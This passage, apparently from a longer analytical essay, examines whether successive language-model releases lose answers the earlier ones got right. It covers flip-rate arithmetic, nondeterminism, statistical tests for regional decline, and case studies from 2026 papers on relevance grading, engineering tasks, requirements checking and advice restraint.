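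*The Hot Mess of AI* reports that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act. Incoherent errors are, roughly, those that vary from one attempt to the next. The effect of size depended on the task, but larger models were more incoherent in several settings. Greater incoherence doesn't necessarily make a model worse. In the BERT experiments, the average error on the sentence task fell from about 26% for MINI to 16% for LARGE, even though the share of that error due to random differences between training runs rose from about 21% to 31%.

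### Which old failures remain

Gema and colleagues also reran nine of the contest tasks on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, all released in 2025. The table compares some of their results with earlier ones. The PaLM column shows how performance changed with size.

| Contest task | PaLM | GPT-4 | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus Tollens | Fell, then recovered | Near-perfect | Above 98% |
| Hindsight Neglect | Fell, then recovered | 100% | Mostly near-perfect |
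| Repetitive Algebra (similar sums with misleading examples) | Rose | Near-perfect | Mostly near-perfect |
| Memo Trap | Fell, then recovered slightly | Worse than guessing | Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without; o3 and o4-mini improved with more |

The failures in logic and those caused by misleading examples had largely disappeared by 2025. Failures on Memo Trap lasted longer. GPT-4 did worse on it than every version of GPT-3, and Claude Sonnet 4 still lost accuracy when it reasoned before answering. Newer models have since replaced all three, so this weakness may also be gone. The nine tasks did not include Prompt Injection, which McKenzie and colleagues had singled out as likely to keep getting worse with size because standard training does not teach models to distinguish instructions from other text.

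Something other than greater size may have fixed the old failures. McKenzie and colleagues doubted that GPT-4 belonged to the same series as its predecessors, and by 2025 developers were also training models to reason before answering. The recovery within the PaLM series is better evidence that size can help, but the largest PaLM model still scored below the smallest on Modus Tollens.

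## How often new versions lose answers the old ones had right

The most direct way to compare two releases is to give both the same questions and count the answers that went from right to wrong. A single such loss may be due to chance and can't refute Gans's assumption. But the counts show how much change an average score can hide, and any test of whether a region got worse has to start from them.

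### Counting flips

A negative flip is an item that the old version answered correctly and the new version answers wrongly. A positive flip is the reverse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, gave 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, to the open models Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. They report the old version's right answers, the negative flips and the gain in accuracy, from which the other cells follow approximately:

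| | Qwen 3 right | Qwen 3 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 right | 880 | 365 (negative flips) | 1,245 |
| Qwen 2.5 wrong | 428 (positive flips) | 1,327 | 1,755 |
| Total | 1,308 | 1,692 | 3,000 |

The 880 questions that both versions got right add the same amount to both scores, so they cancel when we subtract one score from the other. The change in accuracy depends only on the flips:

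change in accuracy = (positive flips − negative flips) / number of items.

Qwen 3's accuracy rose by (428 − 365)/3,000, or 2.1 percentage points. It gained 63 right answers overall, but 793 answers changed between right and wrong. The accuracy figures would have been the same with 63 positive flips and no negative ones.

Researchers define the negative flip rate in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure and defines it as negative flips divided by all items, which gives 365/3,000, or 12.2%, for the Qwen update. Sheng and Lu divide by the items the old version got right, which gives 365/1,245, or 29.3%. Multiplying the second rate by the old version's accuracy gives the first: 29.3% × 41.5% = 12.2%.

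The rate over all items measures how often a user with this mix of questions will meet a new mistake. The rate over previously right answers matters more to someone who uses the model only where it already works. The two rates can rank the same updates in opposite orders. Version 0.3 of a small Mistral model failed 248 of the 449 mathematics problems that version 0.2 had solved. That is 55% of the previously right answers, nearly twice Qwen's rate on MMLU-Pro, but only about 5% of the 5,000 problems in the test, less than half of Qwen's rate.

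Yan and colleagues also compare the number of negative flips with the number expected if the two versions' mistakes were independent. Qwen 2.5 was right on 41.5% of the questions and Qwen 3 was wrong on 56.4%, so independent mistakes would have produced negative flips on about 23% of questions. The actual rate was about half that.

### Rates measured from 2020 to 2024

The early measurements are now history, because they come from models far weaker than today's. They are still useful because some of them separate the effect of an upgrade from the effect of simply training again. Yan and colleagues started from ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and tested replacements for it on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs:

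| Replacement for ResNet-18 | Change in accuracy (points) | Negative flips (share of all images) |
|---|---|---|
| The same network, trained again | −0.1 | 6.4% |
| ResNet-50, a larger network of the same type | +4.4 | 4.9% |
| DenseNet-161, a different type of network | +7.4 | 4.0% |

The better networks lost fewer right answers than a separately trained second copy of the old network did. Many of the losses after an upgrade may therefore come from the randomness of training rather than the developer's deliberate changes. But some losses remain even when the improvement is large. When ResNet-152 replaced AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, it was wrong on about 3% of images where AlexNet had been right.

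In one test, the update made a whole region worse. The old network had learned 500 categories of image, while the new one had learned those and 500 more, which gave it twice as many labels to confuse. On images from the original 500 categories, the error rate rose from 19.3% to 23.7%, and the new network was wrong on 8.1% of images that the old one had classified correctly.

Language classifiers behaved similarly. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, replaced the base version of BERT with the large one on several tasks. On one of them, deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, accuracy rose by only 0.35 points, but 2.8% of all items went from right to wrong. On a test of about 40,000 pairs, that is roughly 1,130 right answers lost and 1,270 gained. When the base version was retrained with a different random seed, 2.3% of items went from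 right to wrong, so moving to the larger model added little to the losses.

Xie and colleagues also found that flips can cluster. They wrote templates to generate 500 pairs of sentences for each test, such as pairs that differ only in a synonym. Their copy of the base model made no mistakes on the synonym test, while five copies of the large model got an average of 77% wrong. On one test of active and passive sentences, the large copies failed on more than 95% of pairs. These look like narrow regions that got worse, but there was only one copy of the base model, and it failed three of the other tests almost completely. Its perfect scores may have come from a crude rule, such as treating any two similar sentences as paraphrases.

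*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) extended the counts to language model updates, with each version first trained further on the task being tested. Negative flips were more common when the overall gain was smaller. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, Llama 2 was only 0.2 points more accurate than Llama 1, and 10.3% of all items were negative flips. The update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 raised accuracy by 37 points, and only 2.5% of items were negative flips.

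Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a weak model has few right answers to lose. Converting their results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from one definition to the other makes this clear:

| Update | Gain in accuracy (points) | Negative flips, share of all items | Negative flips, share of previously right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | 3.2 | 11.6% | 43% |
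| Llama 1 to 2 | 8.6 | 8.5% | 35% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | 18.2 | 5.9% | 20% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | 26.6 | 2.0% | 59% |

Phi 1's successor failed more than half of the problems Phi 1 had solved. Its negative flip rate still looks low because Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of all the problems, and the rate could not exceed that. Among the other three updates, larger gains did come with fewer losses on both measures.

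Echterhoff and colleagues also counted flips in summaries of conversations, where a negative flip meant any drop in a score for overlap with a human-written summary. Llama 2 scored lower than Llama 1 on 49% of the summaries, but about half would score lower by chance if the two versions were equally good and rarely tied. When outputs are scored on a scale, a flip rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers set a minimum drop that counts as a loss.

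Sheng and Lu's newer counts cover five updates of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across six tests, the new versions lost 2.6% to 55% of the answers the old ones had right. On MMLU-Pro they lost 25% to 29%, while their scores changed by −0.6 to +14.2 points. Rates can be lower for current commercial models on easier work. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports a rate of 5.7% for an update of Google's Gemini Flash Lite.

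### Flips without an update

Some answers flip even when nobody has changed the model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters twice on the same 25,282 questions, using the same command and the same type of hardware. They set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable next word, so the two runs should in theory have given identical answers. But 1.3% of the items flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%.

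The cause is rounding. Computers round each intermediate result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two words are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely canceled out, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.14 points.

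A high flip rate is therefore weak evidence that a model got worse. Kübler and colleagues also tested compressed copies of the model, which store some numbers less precisely to save memory and time. One copy flipped 8.7% of items but was as accurate as the original, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, because roughly 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and 1,040 went from wrong to right.

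### Cacioli's study of repeated answers

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tried to separate real changes from luck by asking every question ten times. The test had 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Cacioli compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 (both 8 billion parameters), and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) with Qwen 3 (8 billion, with reasoning mode turned off). The temperature was 0.7, so a model could give different answers to the same question.

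Cacioli adapted the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has changed by more than measurement error. For each question, it is

RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S_diff,

where p_old and p_new are the shares of the ten answers that each version got right. S_diff stands for the measurement error in the difference between them:

S_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²), with SEM = SD × √(1 − r).

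SD is the spread of p across the questions. The reliability, r, measures how closely the results from half of the ten answers agree with those from the other half, adjusted to the full ten. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration. S_diff was 0.085 for the Llama pair and 0.055 for the Qwen pair, so a change of two right answers out of ten was enough to count as reliable for both pairs.

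| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |
| Median size of the reliable changes | 5 answers in 10 | 9 answers in 10 |

Both updates improved the average slightly, but each made the model better on many questions and worse on many others. The size of these changes is the best evidence that they are real. On a typical Qwen question that changed, one version was nearly always right and the other nearly always wrong, which is very unlikely to happen by luck in ten attempts.

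The smaller changes are less convincing. Cacioli used one value of S_diff for all the questions in a pair, and that value is low because the models got many questions right every time or wrong every time. Luck affects scores much more on questions of medium difficulty. If both versions had an even chance of answering a question correctly, their scores would differ by at least two answers in ten about half the time, and each of those differences would count as a reliable change on the index. Cacioli acknowledges that a single value is a simplification, but reports an even larger number of reliable changes when S_diff varied with difficulty.

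In a further analysis, Cacioli excluded questions with scores at the floor or ceiling in both versions, which made up 52% of questions for the Llama pair and 67% for the Qwen pair. Among the remaining questions, 34% improved and 28% deteriorated for Llama, while 47% improved and 39% deteriorated for Qwen. These rates would be misleading as estimates for a whole test, because the excluded questions were mostly questions whose scores didn't change.

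Some of the changes also reflect regression toward the middle, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones. Of the remaining questions that Llama 3 got right at most twice in ten attempts, 163 improved and none got worse. Of those it got right at least eight times, 105 got worse and none improved. Scores near either extreme have almost no room to become more extreme, and some start there partly by luck.

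Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and recounted the reliable changes each time to see how many chance could produce. For Qwen, 95% of the shuffles gave no more than 299 changes in a given direction. The real data had 306 improvements, just above this baseline, and 254 deteriorations, below it. Cacioli therefore notes that chance alone could have produced that many deteriorations.

That result is weaker evidence about the losses than it seems. If we toss a coin to decide the direction of each of Qwen's 560 reliable changes, the 95% limit is also about 299. The baseline thus appears to test whether one direction outnumbers the other, not whether the changes happened. Since there were more improvements than deteriorations, the deteriorations could hardly have exceeded that limit. A better baseline would compare two sets of ten answers from the same version, much as Zhong and colleagues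 compared mixed groups of BERT models.

For Llama, the percentages for the whole test imply about 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, but Cacioli compares 321 and 270 with the shuffled baseline of 229. Only the larger counts exceed that baseline. A coin-toss limit for the smaller counts would be about 230, close to the baseline, which suggests that these are the ones to compare with it. If so, the Llama update shows no clear excess of changes in either direction.

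The results by subject are the most relevant to monotone improvement, because each subject is a region. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, where about two questions improved for every three that deteriorated. Qwen 3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law, where about four questions improved for every five that deteriorated.

Cacioli's statistical tests show that the subjects changed differently, which could happen even if they all improved, so the tests don't show that physics or law got worse. If a quarter of Qwen's reliable changes were in law, there would be about 62 improvements and 78 deteriorations, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The same rough calculation for Llama in physics gives between 2% and 5%, depending on which count is right. That would be suggestive on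 its own, but a loss could have appeared in any of eight combinations of subject and update.

Cacioli argues that regression to the mean can't explain the losses by subject, because it should have affected the same subjects in both pairs. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since the two old models may have had different strengths. Faulty questions are also unlikely to be the main cause. If wrong answer keys were responsible, both updates should have lost correct answers on many of the same questions, but the correlation between the changes in the two pairs was only 0.11.

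Cacioli also scored the Llama pair the usual way, with one answer per question at temperature zero. This method found 329 flips, about a quarter of which were not reliable changes by the index, and it missed 42% of the reliable changes. Both figures depend on the lenient threshold, but they support the recommendation to collect at least three answers per question.

### Why many regions appear to get worse

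Suppose a company tests two versions of a model in 50 regions, with 100 questions in each. The old version's true accuracy is 70% in every region and the new version's is 73%, so monotone improvement holds.

If the company treats the two scores as independent, as it should when each version answers different questions, the standard error of the difference in a region is

√(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.73 × 0.27/100) = 0.064,

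or 6.4 points. The true gain is less than half of that, so there is a 32% chance that a region appears to decline. About 16 of the 50 regions will do so, counting half of the exact ties as declines. The worst region will typically appear to lose about 11 points. A report that a new model improved overall but got worse in 16 of 50 categories is thus just what we should expect from a test this small, even if the model got worse at nothing.

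**Paired tests** reduce the noise by giving both versions the same questions, so that an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The standard error then depends on the flips:

√((share of items that flipped − gain²) / number of items).

If 9% of items are positive flips and 6% are negative flips, the standard error is 3.9 points, and about 11 regions appear to decline instead of 16.

Kübler and colleagues recommend a version of McNemar's test, which ignores the items on which both versions are right or both are wrong. If the two versions are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be negative as positive. In the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 comparison at the start of this section, 428 of the 793 flips were positive. Equally accurate versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time, which makes the gain fairly convincing. Treating the two scores as independent would put that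 chance at about 10%, and the gain would look inconclusive.

In a region with 100 questions and 15 flips, at least 12 of the flips would have to be negative for a test for decline to reach the usual 5% level. That is a net loss of 9 points, so 100 questions are not very informative even though pairing helps.

**Averaging repeated answers** to each question removes some of the remaining noise. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the model's score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test. In the 50-region example, if half of the variance in the paired comparison came from randomness in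 the answers, ten answers per question would reduce the number of apparent declines from about 11 to 7. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), pairing and averaging together reduce the standard error on a 164-question test from about 4 points to 1 or 2.

Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute because it can exaggerate small changes in the model. If the chance of a right answer falls from 51% to 49% between versions, the model can go from always getting the question right to always getting it wrong. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature.

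Related questions add another source of error. If a region's 100 questions concern only ten documents, they provide less information than 100 unrelated ones. Miller found that accounting for such groups roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test.

**Corrections for multiple comparisons** account for the number of regions tested. If no region changed, testing each of 50 at the 5% level would produce 2.5 false alarms on average, with a 92% chance of at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each region is tested at the 0.1% level. In the region with 15 flips, at least 14 would then have to be negative. Correction can also affect how published rankings are interpreted. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, found that among nine models ranked by MMLU score, three of the eight gaps between neighbors were not statistically significant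 after correction for the 36 possible comparisons.

Kübler and colleagues offer another test for when an update may have damaged only one region. They find the region with the largest decline relative to its noise, then repeatedly simulate the flips in every region as coin tosses. If the worst simulated region is rarely as bad as the worst real one, the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. They also propose pooling all the flips into one test, which is better at detecting a small loss spread over many regions but can miss a large loss in one.

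These corrections all make real losses harder to find. In another of Miller's examples, a paired test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 regions, the same formula gives about 2,100 questions per region, or more than 100,000 in total. With only 100 questions per region, a loss would have to be about 14 points to have the same chance of being detected. A corrected test that finds no decline is therefore weak evidence that no region got worse.

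Testing in two rounds requires fewer questions. The company could use the 50 small tests only to choose the five regions that look worst, then write new questions for those. The questions have to be new because a region that looks worst in the first round probably does so partly by chance. Under the same assumptions, about 520 questions per region would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point loss, after correcting for five tests.

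## Regions that got worse between releases

Chance could explain the small apparent declines that Cacioli found in physics and law, but other studies have found declines much too large for that. These studies compare successive versions of one model on a single kind of work, usually with a fixed prompt, so they can show that a region got worse for people who use that prompt. Whether the newer model also lost an ability varies from case to case.

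### Judging search results

The clearest example comes from *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, which Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab published in October 2026. Search engine developers need to know how well each passage of text answers a query, and language models can grade passages much more cheaply than people can. The researchers used two public collections, from 2019 and 2020, in which people had graded passages for relevance from 0 to 3. They had 23 versions from six model lines grade the same passages and counted how often each version gave exactly the human grade.

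The study used two fixed prompts. With UMBRELA, the model grades the passage directly. With EXAM, the model gets a list of questions that a relevant passage should help to answer and scores the passage from 0 to 5 on each one, and those scores determine the grade. The oldest version in each model line wrote the questions, so later versions couldn't do better or worse by writing different ones.

OpenAI's Mini models, in order of release, matched the human grades this often:

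| Model | UMBRELA, 2019 | UMBRELA, 2020 | EXAM, 2019 | EXAM, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 55.8% | 60.3% | 39.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 45.8% | 49.6% | 37.2% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 35.6% | 38.7% | 45.1% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 35.1% | 37.2% | 44.5% | 48.0% |

Upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lowered agreement by more than 20 points with the UMBRELA prompt. With the EXAM prompt, the same upgrade on the same passages raised agreement by 6 points on one collection and 1 on the other. Switching prompts would not have made up for the loss, because GPT-4o Mini with UMBRELA had higher agreement than GPT-5 Mini with either prompt.

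To measure how much the results vary by chance, Yu and colleagues ran each version of Google's Gemini Flash three times on the 2019 passages. The standard deviation of its agreement was below 0.1 points. They didn't repeat the runs for the GPT models, which may be less stable. But chance is a very unlikely explanation for a 20-point fall that appears in both collections and persists in the next release.

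The losses are larger than the study suggests. It reports that GPT-5 Mini misjudged 28.0% of the passages GPT-4o Mini had judged correctly. But that would be at most 17% of all passages, too few to account for a drop in agreement of more than 20 points. The 28.0% must therefore be a share of all passages, so GPT-5 Mini misjudged nearly half of the passages GPT-4o Mini had judged correctly.

The figures for Meta's Llama confirm this. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of judgments from right to wrong and 21.8% from wrong to right. The difference, 15.1 points, matches the average rise in agreement, as it should if both rates are shares of all passages. The 5.7% quoted earlier for Gemini Flash Lite is then also a share of all passages, or about 11% of the answers the older version had right.

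Alibaba's small Qwen models had an even sharper fall. With the EXAM prompt, agreement on the 2019 passages dropped from 47.9% for Qwen 2.5 to 15.2% for Qwen 3, then rose to 56.4% for Qwen 3.5. Small updates did much less damage. Google released Gemini 3.5 to 3.8 Flash within three and a half months, and with UMBRELA the last of these updates turned only 2.3% of judgments from right to wrong.

### Long engineering tasks

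Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOLAB*, tested models on 36 engineering tasks that take hours. Each task starts with a program that works but performs poorly, and the model has between 2 and 12 hours to improve it. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 is the maximum. Each model attempted each task three times. The study includes four pairs of older and newer versions, all from Chinese developers:

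| Category (number of tasks) | Qwen 3.5 Plus to 3.6 Plus | MiMo 2 Pro to 2.5 Pro | MiniMax M2.5 to M2.7 | Kimi K2.5 to K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up software (15) | 0.39 to 0.29 | 0.34 to 0.39 | 0.22 to 0.25 | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Puzzles (10) | 0.37 to 0.26 | 0.45 to 0.64 | 0.27 to 0.26 | 0.45 to 0.48 |
| Developing AI models (7) | 0.42 to 0.39 | 0.35 to 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.46 to 0.42 |
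| Code for graphics chips (4) | 0.25 to 0.00 | 0.27 to 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.12 | 0.28 to 0.25 |
| All tasks (36) | 0.37 to 0.27 | 0.37 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.40 to 0.46 |

Three of the four pairs improved overall, yet half of the 16 category scores fell.

Most of the smaller falls could easily be noise. The newer versions' scores on a single task typically varied by 0.15 to 0.19 between attempts. If the older versions varied as much, the difference between two versions on the four graphics-chip tasks has a standard error of 0.06 to 0.08. Kimi's fall of 0.03 on those tasks is therefore not evidence of a decline, and MiMo's fall of 0.09 is only weak evidence of one.

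Qwen's losses are more convincing. Its scores in software, puzzles and graphics-chip code all fell by between 2.5 and 4 standard errors, and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored zero in every attempt at the graphics-chip tasks. (According to the study's text, the model kept a strong score of 0.88 in developing AI models, but its scores on the seven tasks average 0.39.) However, these standard errors only account for variation between attempts, and four tasks are too few to say much about graphics-chip programming in general.

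### Checking engineering requirements

Engineers write requirements to specify what a system must do, and a badly written one can cause expensive redesigns. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find faults such as ambiguity or two demands in one sentence. The study used 13 requirements from a NASA design contest for a robotic arm on the International Space Station. Three evaluators agreed on about 30 faults, and ten models then checked the requirements 100 times each.

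The F1 score in the table combines the share of real faults that the model found with the share of its warnings that were justified. All figures are medians.

| Model | Real faults found | False alarms, share of sound items | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 24% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27% | 20% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 26% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 25% | 0.30 |

GPT-4o had found almost nothing, so GPT-5 was a large advance, but none of the next three models matched it.

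With 100 runs per model, there is little doubt that GPT-5.5 is worse than GPT-5 on these 13 requirements. It is less certain that GPT-5.5 is worse at checking requirements in general, because repeating the runs doesn't add new faults to find. If we treat the 30 faults as a random sample and the two results as independent, the standard error of the 17-point fall is about 12 points. A second set of 20 requirements, written by students, gives some support for a general decline. GPT-5 scored 0.75 on that set, GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.68.

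Shefa and colleagues say that Anthropic's Claude models also improved unevenly, but their example compares two different lines. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out earlier. Within each line, every newer version did better on the NASA requirements. Opus rose from 0.05 to 0.13 and then 0.40, and Sonnet from 0.18 to 0.29. A user who stayed with one line would have seen no decline. (The abstract also credits the best Claude model with finding 47% of the faults, but that was GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.7 found 33%.)

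### Restraint in giving advice

Unlike the regions so far, emotional support has no right answers, or even expert ones, but a model can still get worse at it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had 49 models hold short conversations with GPT-5.5, which played a person in distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored the replies on a ten-point scale for nine qualities, including advice restraint, which means not offering solutions to someone who only wants to be heard.

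Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, advice restraint fell by 2.44 points (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17). The average of all nine qualities fell by only 0.32, so a company that looked only at the average would have missed most of the change. Of the 26 upgrades studied, no other lowered restraint by more than 0.47 points. With so many upgrades and qualities to search, one large fall might have appeared by chance, so Huang and colleagues shuffled the data to check. A fall this large came up less than 0.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 later regained 1.71 points.

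The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave GPT-5's ordinary replies an average of 5.9 out of 10 for restraint, while GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 gave them between 8.1 and 8.5. By those two judges' scores, GPT-5 can be at most 1.9 points worse than GPT-4.1. The direction of the change is much less doubtful, because it also shows up in a measure that doesn't use an AI judge. A search for phrases such as "you should" found unsolicited advice in 35% of GPT-5's turns and 18% of GPT-4.1's.

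An earlier draft of the study reported a second decline, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.63 points lower on restraint than Opus 4.6. But the two models had only four scenarios in common. When the researchers ran both on the same 30 scenarios, Opus 4.7 scored 0.30 points higher on restraint and slightly higher on the other eight qualities, so they withdrew the claim. The 0.30-point difference isn't statistically significant, so the matched data show no clear change in restraint.

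The researchers also withdrew a claim that reasoning was harmful, because of a similar mismatch. Three models built for reasoning had scored about two points lower on restraint than ordinary chat models, but each comparison involved two different models. When the researchers switched reasoning on and off in each of 11 models, reasoning significantly lowered restraint in none and raised it in three.

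### Judging research proposals

One of the most recent possible declines involves GPT-6.2 Astra. *TASTE*, a test that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, has a model choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model at the time agreed with the experts on 60% of pairs. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

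On 92 pairs, a fall from 60% to 50% is only nine fewer agreements with the experts, 46 instead of 55. If the two results are independent, equally good models would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. The 60% itself isn't clearly better than guessing, since coin tosses would land at least that far from 50% about 8% of the time. It was also the best score among several models, so it was probably partly luck.

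Both models judged the same pairs, so a paired test could be more sensitive, but a net loss of nine would be significant only if no more than 17 pairs had changed between right and wrong. The 60% may also not be the score of Astra's predecessor, so even a real difference might not mean that this line of models got worse. The result is weak evidence of a decline, though it is a good reason to write more pairs.

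### Lost ability or changed behavior

A model's capability is what it can do when someone prompts it well, and its behavior is what it does with the prompt it actually gets. An update can change behavior without reducing capability, and a test with a fixed prompt doesn't show whether capability fell or only behavior changed.

This distinction was central to a 2023 dispute. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported that its accuracy at telling whether a number is prime had fallen from 84% to 51%. Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

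In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model would get full marks by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". When they tested numbers that weren't prime, the March version usually called them prime too. In their view, neither version could do the task, and the update had only changed which answer GPT-4 gave by default.

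Their objection doesn't fully explain the later figures of 84% and 51%, which come from a revised test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on that test, which could explain the 51% in June but not the 84% in March. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. If they are right, that part was also a change in behavior.

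Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about the study's programming test, which counted an answer as correct only if it would run exactly as written. The June version had started adding formatting marks around its code, so even correct code failed. A programmer who copied the code by hand would hardly have noticed, but a company whose software ran the answers automatically would have had a broken product.

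We can change the prompt to test whether a model has kept an ability. In the study of emotional support, the researchers added an instruction to listen and not to advise unless asked. GPT-5's restraint rose from 5.9 to 9.3 and GPT-4.1's from 8.3 to 9.0, so with the instruction GPT-5 was at least as restrained as its predecessor. The other two judges measured an improvement less than half as large for GPT-5, but it was still significant. GPT-5 had kept the ability to hold back but used it less by default.

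The search results also look partly like a change in behavior. With UMBRELA, GPT-5 Mini matched far fewer human grades than GPT-4o Mini, but the correlation between model and human grades fell only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the 2019 passages and from 0.55 to 0.54 on the 2020 ones. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, exact agreement fell by 15 points on one collection and 11 on the other, while the correlation rose on both.

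That can happen if a newer model uses the grading scale differently. Suppose humans grade four passages 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a stricter model grades them 0, 0, 1 and 2. Only one grade in four matches, but the correlation is 0.94. Converting the new model's grades to the old scale might recover much of the lost agreement, although Yu and colleagues did not test this.

The researchers looked for causes in the written reasoning of the Gemini Flash models. Gemini 3.8 Flash sorted thousands of lost judgments by type of mistake, and the researchers checked 50 of them by hand. With EXAM, a third of the losses came from grading slightly relevant passages 0, which fits a stricter scale. In another 18%, the model reasoned correctly and then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. The exact shares are uncertain because Gemini 3.8 Flash was itself one of the models under study.

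A change in strictness can't explain the results on engineering requirements as easily. The share of faults GPT-5.5 found fell from 47% to 30%, while the share of sound items it wrongly flagged stayed at about 25%. If it had only become more reluctant to report faults, its false alarms would have fallen too. With this prompt, it had become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. A better prompt might still restore its performance, and Shefa and colleagues deliberately used a basic one.

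For long tasks, the equivalent of the prompt includes the harness, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. On 25 of the *AUTOLAB* tasks, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 with one harness and 0.64 with another that prompted it to keep improving its solution. That gap is larger than any change between versions in the study. Qwen 3.6 Plus often ran out of time without submitting anything, and in one task threw away its best solution because it wrongly decided the solution broke the rules. A different harness might have prevented some of these failures, but Xu and colleagues did not try one with Qwen.

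If a prompt restores the earlier release's performance, the newer model still has the ability. Failed prompts can't prove that the ability is gone, however many are tried. Even with the better of two prompts, GPT-5 Mini did worse than GPT-4o Mini, but a third might have closed the gap.

Monotone improvement fails in either case, because the prompt is part of the task in Gans's model. But a change in behavior is usually easier to fix, since the user may only have to add a sentence to the prompt.

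### Evidence of broad improvement

The study of search results found more improvement than its examples suggest. Across both prompts and both collections, agreement rose in 42 of the 68 steps from one release to the next and fell in 26. Between the oldest and newest version of each model line, it rose in 21 of 24 comparisons, and the three exceptions all come from GPT Mini. Gemini Flash Lite and Llama improved at every step. The 24 comparisons overlap, so they are closer to six independent cases, but they suggest that most setbacks lasted only a release or two.

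Progress also varied between model lines from the same developer. With UMBRELA, agreement on the 2019 passages fell from 45.8% for GPT-4.1 Mini to 35.1% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Over the same generations, it rose from 39.4% to 51.1% for OpenAI's smaller Nano models.

In the study of emotional support, newer generations usually did better too. Among Qwen models with about 30 billion parameters, the overall score rose by about 3 points over several generations. But some of the study's gains shrank with a different judge, so apparent improvements need as much checking as apparent declines. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, restraint rose by 1.42 points with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, 1.00 with GPT-5.4, and 0.38 with GLM-5. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, an increase of 0.43 points with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge nearly disappeared with the other two. Sonnet 4.6 also scored Opus 4.7, so Opus 4.7's small gains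 may reflect the judge's bias toward its own family.

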